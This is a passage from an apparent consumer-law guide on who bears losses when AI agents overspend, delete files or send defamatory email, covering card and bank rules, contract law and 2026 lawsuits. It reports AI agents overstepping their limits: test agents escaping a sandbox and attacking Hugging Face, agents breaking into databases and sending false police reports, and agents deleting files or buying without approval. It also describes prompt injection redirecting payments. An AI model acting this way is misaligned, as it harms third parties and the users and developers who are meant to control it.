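Ruth should contact the airline first. Under US Department of Transportation rules, an airline must either let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold a fare for 24 hours without payment, provided they book at least seven days before departure. Most airlines choose the refund. If Ruth reads her confirmation email that evening, she can probably get all $1,900 back. The rule doesn't apply to online travel agencies, although many offer something similar.

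After the first day, the fare's conditions apply, and a non-refundable ticket may be worth only a credit toward another flight. Whether the user can return other purchases depends on the shop, because American law gives no general right to return goods bought online. A payment service built for agents does not change this. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that merchants keep control of returns when OpenAI's agents pay through its new wallet.

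Some merchants don't want agents as customers. According to Constantin, United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site. If an agent got past such a block, the merchant could complain, but it would have little reason to insist on keeping the order.

Ruth should send her message the same day, saying that she did not intend to buy the ticket and wants to cancel it. She must not use the ticket, because the card rules and contract law both protect customers much less if they take the benefit of the purchase.

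### Credit cards: the $50 limit

Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. If the ticket counts as unauthorised use, Ruth owes at most $50 and the card issuer must cancel the other $1,850. Visa and Mastercard generally waive the $50 too. The issuer must prove that the use was authorised.

A charge is unauthorised only if someone other than the cardholder made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit from it. Actual authority is what the user allowed. *Delegating to Machines* (Mathews, Radke and colleagues, 2026) explains that apparent authority depends on what the merchant reasonably believed, for example because the order came through the user's logged-in account. The airline saw a valid card and a normal booking, but not the $300 limit.

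*Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991) suggests how a court might treat such a private limit. A company had lent its fuel card to a pilot for certain flights, and the pilot charged about $89,000 to it for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company responsible because lending the card had made the pilot appear authorised to buy fuel. Ruth's issuer would argue that she made the agent appear authorised in the same way when she connected her card.

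It is also unclear who "used" the card, since software is not a legal agent. A court could treat the agent as Ruth's tool, so that she made the purchase herself and the $50 limit does not apply. It could instead treat the provider as the card's user, but Ruth had given the provider access. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky", but they look more unfavourable than murky for a user who deliberately connected the card.

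Ruth's position would be much better if she had never connected the card. An agent that can read her browser or email might still find a saved card number and use it. She would then have done nothing to make the agent appear authorised, and an update that gave the agent this access by default would not be her act.

Regulation Z also lets customers dispute billing errors in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Billing errors include charges for goods that the customer did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. This would help if the agent ordered a blue coat and a red one arrived, but it would not help with the airline ticket, because the airline sold the ticket it advertised.

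### Bank transfers and debit cards

Regulation E covers debit cards, bank transfers and payment apps linked to a bank account. A customer who loses a card or password owes at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, but can owe up to $500 if they wait longer. If a customer does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, they can lose any money taken from the account after that deadline.

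Late notice can raise a customer's liability to as much as $500, but only by adding later withdrawals that prompt notice would have prevented. Suppose a court accepted that the ticket was an unauthorised payment from Ruth's debit card and treated her like a customer with a stolen card. If she waited ten days to report it, she would still owe only $50 for the ticket. If the agent had also bought a $600 hotel stay on the ninth day, she would owe $500 in total.

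But the regulation excludes transfers made by a person to whom the customer gave the card or password, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, the customer is fully liable even if that person goes beyond what the customer allowed. A parent who lends a debit card for groceries has no claim against the bank if the borrower buys a games console. Ruth's bank would compare the agent to that borrower, and her $300 limit would not help her.

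A user who finds a charge she did not approve should immediately tell her bank in writing that the agent no longer has permission to use her account. This notice gives her a strong claim to recover any later payments, though it does not reverse the first. She should also disconnect the account from the agent, because the agent's provider may not know that she has written to the bank.

Regulation E is more favourable to the customer than Regulation Z in one respect, because only actual authority counts. A merchant's reasonable belief that the agent had authority does not count against the customer. If Ruth never gave the agent her debit card and it found the number by itself, she has a good claim.

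Banks also cannot contract out of these limits, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. The regulation's commentary forbids banks to hold customers liable for more because they were careless. A customer who successfully sues a bank can recover actual losses, between $100 and $1,000 in additional damages, and legal fees, which could make even a small claim worth a lawyer's time. The customer must normally sue within a year.

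### Paying the wrong person

Suppose the agent pays Ruth's $1,200 rent to a stranger with the same name as her landlord. If the bank followed the instruction exactly, it made no error of its own, and it will treat the agent as someone Ruth gave access to. The bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money but often cannot force it to. Ruth may also claim repayment from the recipient, who generally has no right to keep money sent by mistake. She is unlikely to recover much if she can't find the recipient or they have spent the money.

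A payment caused by fraud may be different. If a thief tricks a customer into revealing a password and then uses it, Regulation E treats the transfer as unauthorised. If the thief persuades the customer to send the money, banks usually treat it as authorised. Prompt injection falls between these situations, because the thief's hidden text controls the agent and the agent sends the money. Ruth could argue that the thief made the transfer with access obtained by fraud. The bank would answer that her own software made it, using access she had given. Ruth's argument fits the rule's purpose better, since she never chose to pay the thief, but no reported case has tested it.

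### Undoing the contract

Ruth probably has a contract with the airline, because section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets software form a contract that nobody reviewed. The act dates from 1999, and its drafters generally treated an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. But their comments allowed for courts to reconsider if artificial intelligence enabled programs to act "autonomously, and not just automatically".

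Section 10 lets a customer reverse a mistake that the merchant's system gave them no chance to prevent or correct. On learning of the error, the customer must promptly notify the merchant, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and take no benefit from it. The typical case is a shopper who types 10 instead of 1 on a website that has no confirmation page.

Ruth's case does not fit the wording well. The section covers an error *the individual* makes when dealing with *another person's* electronic agent, but Ruth's own agent made the error when dealing with the airline. Mathews and colleagues summarise the rule more broadly, as a chance to escape a contract that an individual made in error "using the agent", and the Stanford article on electronic agents supports a similar reading.

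Ruth could argue that the agent belongs to the provider, and that she erred by giving it an ambiguous instruction that it never let her correct. The airline could still respond that its checkout page showed the full price and asked for confirmation. The airline probably should not bear a loss that arose because the provider left out a confirmation step. Ruth would have a better argument against a merchant whose system accepted the agent's order in one step, without showing a total.

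If section 10 doesn't apply, ordinary contract law still lets a person get out of some contracts made by mistake, especially when the other party knew or should have known of the mistake. An order for 400 umbrellas to a private address might be unusual enough to alert a seller, but a $1,900 fare is not unusual enough to alert an airline.

Regulation Z lets cardholders raise many of their claims against a merchant when the card issuer demands payment. They must have tried to settle with the merchant first, and the purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. Courts have not settled where an online purchase takes place. The right covers only the unpaid part of the charge, so Ruth should dispute the ticket before paying that part of her bill. Debit cards carry no equivalent right, which is a good reason to give an agent a credit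 card instead.

| Route | Main condition | What Ruth would still lose on the $1,900 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's 24-hour refund | She books directly, at least seven days ahead, and cancels in time | Nothing |
| Unauthorised credit card use | The agent had no actual, implied or apparent authority | At most $50 |
| Unauthorised debit payment | She never gave the agent access to the account | At most $50 if she reports it in time |
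| Undoing the contract | A court reads section 10 broadly, or the airline should have noticed the mistake | Nothing |
| Contract claim against the provider | The provider broke a promise, and its liability cap applies | $1,700 or $1,780, with a cap of $200 or $120 |

### The in-app purchase cases

If neither the airline nor the bank pays, Ruth has to claim against the provider. Her loss is purely financial, so the economic loss rule will probably defeat negligence and product liability claims that might have succeeded for her photos. Consumer protection law is more promising, and the closest precedents on defaults that let software spend money are three cases the FTC brought against app stores in 2014.

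Children bought virtual items inside games, often without knowing they were spending real money, and app stores billed their parents. One parent told the FTC that her daughter had spent $2,600 in a single game.

| Company | How the store allowed charges | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Apple (settled 2014) | Entering a password once allowed 15 minutes of further purchases | At least $32.5 million |
| Google (settled 2014) | No password at first; later, one password opened a 30-minute window | At least $19 million |
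| Amazon (liability ruling 2016) | No password at first; later, a password only for some purchases | More than $70 million in charges eligible |

The FTC argued that billing people without their express, informed consent was unfair under the three-part test it had applied to FrostWire. Amazon fought the case, and in April 2016 a federal judge in Seattle found that the charges had caused substantial injury. Although Amazon refunded many customers who complained, the judge reasoned that people had to spend time noticing the charges and asking for refunds. Amazon's published policy also said that in-app purchases were final.

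Amazon pointed out that parents could have turned on parental controls. The judge did not think they could reasonably have avoided the charges, because someone who downloads a game marked "free" has little reason to look for a setting that blocks purchases. That reasoning is Ruth's best answer to a provider that says the settings menu was always available. The judge also found that asking for consent would not have spoiled the convenience of mobile shopping. An employee's description of the situation as "near house on fire" in internal emails also hurt Amazon's case.

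Apple's case is closer to the way agents are developing. Parents did approve a purchase, but Apple did not tell them on the screen that entering their password would also allow any purchases made in the next 15 minutes. A provider that treats approval of one purchase as permission for later ones has the same problem if it does not say so clearly. FTC commissioner Joshua Wright dissented from the Apple settlement, arguing that the 15-minute window saved time for the great majority of users and that only a tiny share had complained. The majority replied that Apple could keep the window as long as it told people about it. Disclosure is a small burden on a provider, so Wright's argument about convenience doesn't justify leaving it out.

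These cases are less useful for getting money from an agent's provider. Private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the provision behind the Amazon case does not let courts order refunds. Ruth could make the same argument about unfairness under California's Unfair Competition Law, but restitution covers money the defendant took. App stores billed the customer and kept a share of each sale, whereas OpenAI, according to Constantin, takes no share of purchases through its wallet for now. A provider in OpenAI's position could therefore argue that Ruth should ask the airline for her money back.

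### What Dots and Muse promise

OpenAI's and Meta's agents now ask before they buy. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). It built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and launched it on November 13 for US ChatGPT Pro subscribers who use its Dots agents. According to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one.

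With this design, the $1,900 fare would have appeared on Ruth's screen before any money moved. Each approval also creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy, which would settle many arguments about authority. Ruth has excellent evidence if the record shows she approved $300 and the airline charged $1,900, but her claim is almost hopeless if it shows she approved $1,900 without reading.

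The check applies to the wallet, but users can give their Dots other accounts and payment methods. OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for these transactions and require them to monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. Under these terms, customers therefore rely on the card and bank rules to dispute a transaction.

GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. According to Axios, a component called Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user. If Sentinel allowed a purchase without sending it to the user, the promise of separate approval could support a deception claim.

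Muse can pay through Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe. At more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses the payment method the customer has saved there, according to Stripe. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase. A $300 limit would block a $1,900 fare, whatever the model had misunderstood. If Ruth's provider had nothing like it, she could cite the virtual card as evidence that such a safeguard was feasible.

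Users are more likely to catch a wrong price than a wrong product on an approval screen. GeekRadar gives the example of shoes in the wrong size, which would cost what the user expected. Whether the user can get a refund then depends on the protections offered. OpenAI says that cards keep their existing protections for "eligible disputes", and Constantin's example is a defective item, which is the merchant's fault and not the agent's. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes broader protections through Link, including no-fee returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. That guarantee could cover working shoes that the agent chose badly, but depending on its conditions, it may not cover an airline ticket.

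OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents make purchases without approving each one, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The default limit would then matter more than the approval screen. A limit that the user set and the payment system enforced would protect Ruth well, but a high limit already filled in on a setup page would raise the same question about consent as Apple's 15-minute window.

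### Banks and regulators in late 2026

Banks are trying to avoid bearing the losses themselves. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank has told customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. Other banks are blocking agents. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the use of agents in financial transactions to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

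A clause like Wells Fargo's cannot override Regulation E. Such a clause matters most where the regulation already favours the bank, as when a customer knowingly gave an agent access. If the agent took the account details without permission, the clause should not make the customer liable.

Banks do have a problem with evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes a banking conference discussion of how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Ruth can help by attaching her instruction and the agent's log to her dispute, though this carries some risk because the same records may show that she gave the agent her card.

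Regulators have said little about who should pay. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, warned in September 2026 that a business remains answerable for the mistakes of any AI agent it uses. That clearly covers a shop whose own agent overcharges a customer, but it less clearly covers a provider whose agent overspends on a customer's behalf. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining banks' liability policies on agents, including whether they are unfair. A finding of unfairness could help customers whose bank relied on such a policy to refuse a refund, but it would not by itself change the rule that people are liable for payments made by someone they gave access to.

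## Claims by people who never accepted the terms, and by governments

Wells Fargo and OpenAI can write terms that hold their customers responsible for their agents, but those terms don't bind people who never accepted them. Suppose Ruth shared the photo folder with her sister Miriam, who kept scanned documents there, and the agent's command erased those too. Miriam pays a recovery firm $2,000. She has never used the agent, so no arbitration clause, class waiver or $120 cap applies to her. She can sue the provider in court for the full amount.

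### An outsider's advantages and their limits

Miriam could lose this advantage if she has her own account with the provider. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers almost any dispute about its service, so the company might invoke it against a ChatGPT user even when someone else's agent destroyed her files. Disney tried a similar argument based on its streaming terms. Miriam could reply that her loss has nothing to do with her own account, and a California judge would probably agree. Even so, she should check which terms she has accepted and avoid opening an account during the dispute.

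She should also base her claim on tort law, because if she sues over a promise the provider made to Ruth, a court may decide that she cannot rely on the contract while rejecting its arbitration clause.

Outsiders lack some of the claims that customers have. Miriam bought nothing, so the Consumers Legal Remedies Act does not help her, and she can hardly claim to have relied on a product page she never saw. She can still sue under strict product liability if the agent counts as a product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended that protection to bystanders, reasoning that they need it more than buyers do because they have no chance to inspect or choose the product.

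The economic loss rule also applies to strangers. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away, local businesses sued for lost trade. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that they could not recover in negligence because the leak had not damaged their property or injured anyone for whom they were claiming. A restaurant that loses an evening's income because someone's agent made 40 false bookings would probably lose a negligence claim for the same reason. To avoid the rule, Miriam, like her sister, needs a court to accept that files are property.

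### Agency law and software

Miriam can sue Ruth, the provider or both. Agency law may not settle which of them is responsible. Its basic rule is that a person who acts through another is responsible for what the other does within their authority, but the questions Frankfurt Kurnit thinks courts might borrow from it, about authority and later approval, mainly concern purchases and offers.

The most important rule in agency law for accidents is that an employer pays for harm its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If courts applied that rule to software, Ruth would owe Miriam $2,000 no matter how careful Ruth had been.

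American law has so far tended toward the opposite approach. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law written by judges, lawyers and professors, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as an agent. On that view, Ruth is like someone whose lawnmower throws a stone through a window. She pays if she used the program carelessly, and the manufacturer may have to pay if the program was defective. The *Restatement* predates programs that plan their own steps, but its approach still makes sense for consumers. An employer can train, supervise and dismiss an employee, whereas Ruth could not even prevent the update that changed her agent's default.

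*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its own software. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. According to the tribunal's summary, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

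The tribunal found the airline itself negligent, so it did not need agency law to reach that result. Its decision does not bind American courts, but the reasoning would help someone harmed by a shop's or a provider's own agent. It is less useful against Ruth because she subscribed to a product that someone else designed and kept changing, whereas Air Canada chose the chatbot, offered it to the public and had a commercial relationship with the person it misled.

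### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. He sued Workday, not the employers. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the main discrimination claims proceed. Federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents, and Workday could be one because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it.

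Lin's theory in this case treated Workday the company as the agent, although news summaries often describe the software that way. The theory therefore does not conflict with the *Restatement*. It also suggests an argument for Ruth. If her provider is the agent, it resembles an independent contractor, such as a removal firm, more than an employee, because she sets the goal and the provider controls the method. A contractor is liable for its own carelessness, but the person who hired it generally is not.

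In May 2025, Lin allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over may join. That decision was preliminary. Workday denies discriminating and can ask her to split up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) mentions the ruling that let the claims proceed but no final judgment, so anyone who cites *Mobley* should check the court's docket for later rulings. The case also depends on the wording of employment statutes, so Miriam could use it as an analogy but not as a precedent.

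### The shared folder

Miriam's claim against Ruth would be for negligence. She would argue that Ruth set an agent to work on a folder containing another person's documents, with a vague instruction and no backup, and left the house. Ruth would answer that her agent had asked before every deletion for ten months and that nobody told her it had stopped asking. This is a good defence if Ruth never saw a notice, but a much weaker one if she had read about the new default or if the agent had already deleted something by mistake the week before.

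Miriam would make the same arguments about design and testing against the provider as Ruth, but her claim is simpler because she had no notice to dismiss and no settings menu to neglect. AB 316 also prevents the provider from blaming the agent's autonomy. Its best argument against her is that she kept the only copy of her documents in a folder that other people could change.

Suppose a jury puts 70% of the fault on the provider, 20% on Ruth and 10% on Miriam. Miriam's award falls to $1,800. In California, defendants who share responsibility are each liable for all of a claimant's economic loss, so Miriam can collect the $1,800 from either the provider or Ruth, and whoever pays can normally recover the other's share.

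| Who pays Miriam first | What that party can then claim | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Provider pays $1,800 | $400 from Ruth, her share of the fault | Ruth may be unable to pay |
| Provider pays $1,800 and relies on an indemnity | $1,800 from Ruth, plus the provider's legal fees | Courts read indemnities narrowly |
| Ruth pays $1,800 | $1,400 from the provider | The arbitration clause and perhaps the $120 cap |

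The last row shows why Miriam should not sue only her sister, Ruth. If she did, Ruth would have to recover the provider's share under the terms she had accepted, and the provider would argue that its cap covers that claim too. Ruth could end up bearing almost $1,700 of a loss for which the jury held her 20% responsible.

An indemnity clause like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms could make the result worse for Ruth. If the provider had spent $20,000 on lawyers, it could ask her for $21,800. Her best defence is that courts read these clauses narrowly when the company itself was negligent, as it was here if the jury blamed its default setting. She could also argue that the clause is unconscionable in a $20 subscription. PYMNTS, summarising Frankfurt Kurnit's analysis, notes that courts may be sceptical of a company that disclaims responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled.

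Ruth could try to end the dispute by settling with Miriam. If a California judge finds that the settlement was made in good faith, the provider can no longer ask Ruth to contribute according to her share of the fault, but it can still bring a claim against her under an express indemnity clause. Household insurance may not help either, because many policies cover damage only to tangible property.

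### A defamatory email

An agent can also harm a third party with words. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to complain about a plumber who never came back to finish a job. The agent finds a neighbourhood mailing list and falsely tells its 60 members, under her name, that the plumber has a conviction for fraud. The plumber loses work.

As a private person suing for defamation, the plumber must show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact and was at least negligent. If Ruth approved the draft, she published it, and her main defence is that she had reason to believe the accusation. If the agent's default let it send email without asking, she can say that she neither wrote nor saw the message. A jury would have to decide whether she was careless to tell the agent about her grievance and give it access to her email account. Once she learns about the message, she should send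 a correction to the same 60 people. If she stands by the accusation instead, a court could treat her as having adopted it.

The provider would probably cite *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist did not believe the answer. Ruth's neighbours saw no such warning and received what looked like an ordinary email from someone they knew. The plumber's case against the provider would therefore be stronger than Walters's.

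Both defendants might also rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects providers and users of online services from liability for information that someone else supplied. The provider would struggle to show that someone else supplied the accusation, because its own model composed it. Ruth has a better argument that someone else supplied the words, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the California Supreme Court applied the law to an individual who reposted someone else's article. But courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to AI-generated text, and she would lose the argument if her own instruction had suggested the fraud.

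### Platforms that refuse agents

A website's operator can also be the injured third party. In March 2026, a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. PYMNTS explains that the customers' permission was not enough under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, because Amazon had not authorised the access. Perplexity's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in June.

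Amazon sued the provider and not its customers, as most platforms would. The act requires intentional access without permission and, for most civil claims, at least $5,000 of loss. An ordinary user whose agent strays onto a forbidden site is therefore unlikely to be sued, and is more likely to lose their account.

### What an attorney general can do

A state government has not accepted the provider's terms either. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement did not prevent a federal agency from suing and seeking compensation for that employee. In the *Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases* (2023), a California appeals court applied the same principle to state officials seeking money for drivers who had agreed to arbitrate. California's attorney general could therefore ask a court to order refunds for Ruth and other subscribers whose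 own class action would fail.

The attorney general also has an easier case to prove. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private claimants must have lost money or property, but the state doesn't have to show that anyone did. It can also subpoena documents before it sues, whereas Ruth would still have to guess at that stage what the provider's tests had found. District attorneys and the city attorneys of some large cities can bring similar cases.

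Courts can impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and they have wide discretion over what counts as one. If each of the 5,000 customers in the earlier example counted as one violation, the maximum would be $12.5 million, more than twice their combined loss. Judges often award less than the maximum. In a 2022 case over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld $1,250 per violation against Johnson & Johnson, which still came to $302 million. Penalties go to public funds, so Ruth would benefit only if the state also won refunds.

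Other states can exert pressure before suing. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI in August about its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They directed OpenAI to keep everything related to the incident. Ruth's own preservation letter is similar, but a company is more likely to take such a request seriously when it comes from 15 states. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the group's position that OpenAI ran the model without adequate safeguards or oversight.

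An attorney general chooses which cases to bring and does not represent individuals. Ruth can still report her loss to the office for free. A few hundred similar reports about one update would give the office a reason to investigate.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were running experimental models in the company's tests. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the agents escaped a flawed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face contacted it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of an escape, and that it has admitted losing control of agents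 more than 80 times during testing.

According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, carrying out some 17,600 actions. Hugging Face got the same total when it reconstructed its logs. California also alleges that OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki.

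California accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. California Attorney General Bonta argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. PYMNTS makes the same point about businesses, observing that the hacked company ordinarily pays for the cleanup.

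California wants an order to end the nuisance, the return of money or surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation. The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. The maximum would be $44 million if every action against Hugging Face counted, but little more than $200,000 if each admitted loss of control were counted instead.

OpenAI does not deny that the attack happened. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Bonta disputes this, and the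 state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (CyberScoop, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

The facts of California's case are very different from Ruth's. The state objects to experiments on unreleased models, and it acknowledges in its complaint that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but omits or removes them in testing. A provider defending a consumer default would quote that passage. Public nuisance is also a poor fit for deleted photos, because when 5,000 households each lose their own files, the harms are private.

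The state's argument about foreseeability is more useful to Ruth. Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and took destructive steps to finish their tasks, so it should have expected an attack even if it could not have predicted this one. Ruth needs a judge to accept the same reasoning about deletions. The state's deception claim is also similar to hers, because the state compares what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what the company did internally. A ruling for California on either point would be persuasive in a consumer case, and the litigation may make internal documents public.

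### The nonprofits' complaint and the other states

Four days before California sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits had filed their own case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

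- building AI that improves itself
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that can get free of their developers

The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Their examples include agents that entered an Australian government healthcare database, got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are injuries to outsiders, but the complaint is mainly about whether such models should exist, not which permission mode a customer receives. California judges can refuse an injunction under this law if granting it would require them to set complex economic policy, and the companies would probably object on that ground to an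 order halting an industry.

The nonprofits' basis for suing may be more useful to consumers than their request. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms these models threaten (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted such a diversion of resources as a loss that lets an organisation sue, provided it did not spend them merely to prepare the lawsuit. A consumer group that had spent staff time helping people recover deleted files could therefore sue for something narrower, such as clear notice before a provider loosens a default. An arbitration clause would not block the suit unless the group had itself accepted the provider's terms.

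Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). There was no ruling yet when Bot Mutiny published its article on November 13.

Florida's case against OpenAI is closer to a consumer dispute because it concerns a product on sale. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1 for deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General accuses them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. In September, the state also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Pusateri responded, according to Claims Journal, that safety rules should apply to the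 whole industry and "not just one company". Pusateri added that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight more states sued in October over similar harms. Boone reports that OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

| Case | Conduct at issue | What the claimant wants | Closest link to a default claim |
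|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Attacks by agents in internal tests | Changed practices, surrender of profits, $2,500 per violation | Foreseeability; promises about safeguards |
| Nonprofits v. five AI companies | Development and release of frontier models | A halt to new models | An organisation's right to sue |
| Florida v. OpenAI | ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users | Court orders, damages, surrender of profits, up to $10,000 per violation | Strict liability and deception claims over a consumer product |

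If the strict liability claim in Florida's suit survives, a court will have treated ChatGPT as a product in a case brought by a state, and claimants elsewhere could cite that ruling against the maker of an agent. The suit is about what a chatbot tells people, so the court will not decide whether a deleted file is property or whether an agent should ask before acting.

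## Choosing between small claims, mass arbitration and a class action

An attorney general may win refunds for customers like Ruth, but Ruth cannot force an attorney general to take her case. If she acts for herself, she can go to small claims court, arbitrate alone or alongside many others, or join a class action. Her choice depends mostly on the provider's terms and on how many other people lost files.

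### Small claims court

California's small claims courts hear claims by individuals for up to $12,500. Filing costs $30 for a claim of $1,500 or less, and the court usually sets a hearing 20 to 70 days later. Lawyers cannot appear for either side. The provider would have to send an employee, which could easily cost more than Ruth is claiming, so it may offer her a refund first. If the provider ignores the case, she still has to show the judge her evidence, but nobody will be there to dispute it.

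Most providers' terms, including OpenAI's, allow this route. An Anthropic customer from another part of California might have to travel to San Francisco or ask to appear remotely. A Californian with a claim against SpaceXSI could cite SB 940 to argue for suing in California instead of Texas.

A hearing may last only 15 minutes, so Ruth should lead with her simplest argument. If the provider promised on the product page that the agent would always ask before deleting, she can hand the judge a copy of the page, the command log and the $900 invoice. A design defect claim is harder to present in that time, and small claims procedure doesn't let her question the provider's engineers beforehand. She should also bring a one-page answer to the liability cap. Her best argument is that the Consumers Legal Remedies Act voids waivers, but she can seek damages under that act only if she sent the required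 notice at least 30 days before suing.

Ruth cannot appeal if she loses, but if the provider loses, it can ask for a new hearing before a different judge and bring a lawyer. Whatever the result, she generally cannot claim for the same loss again, so a small claims judgment would probably exclude her from a later class settlement over the deleted files. The judgment also would not require the provider to change its default for anyone else.

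### Arbitrating alone

If Ruth files an individual demand with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), one of the largest US arbitration bodies, she pays $225. Under the AAA's *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedule* (2026), the provider pays $375 for filing, $1,400 for case management and $500 for a hearing, plus $300 an hour for the arbitrator. If the arbitrator works five hours, the provider's total is $3,775.

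OpenAI's terms instead use National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM). Under NAM's *Consumer Fee Schedule* (2026), Ruth would also pay $225, but the provider would pay $5,530 for the same five hours, because NAM charges $650 an hour. Either bill is more than twice her claim, so a provider that considered only her case would pay her. A provider may still refuse because it expects other customers to ask for the same.

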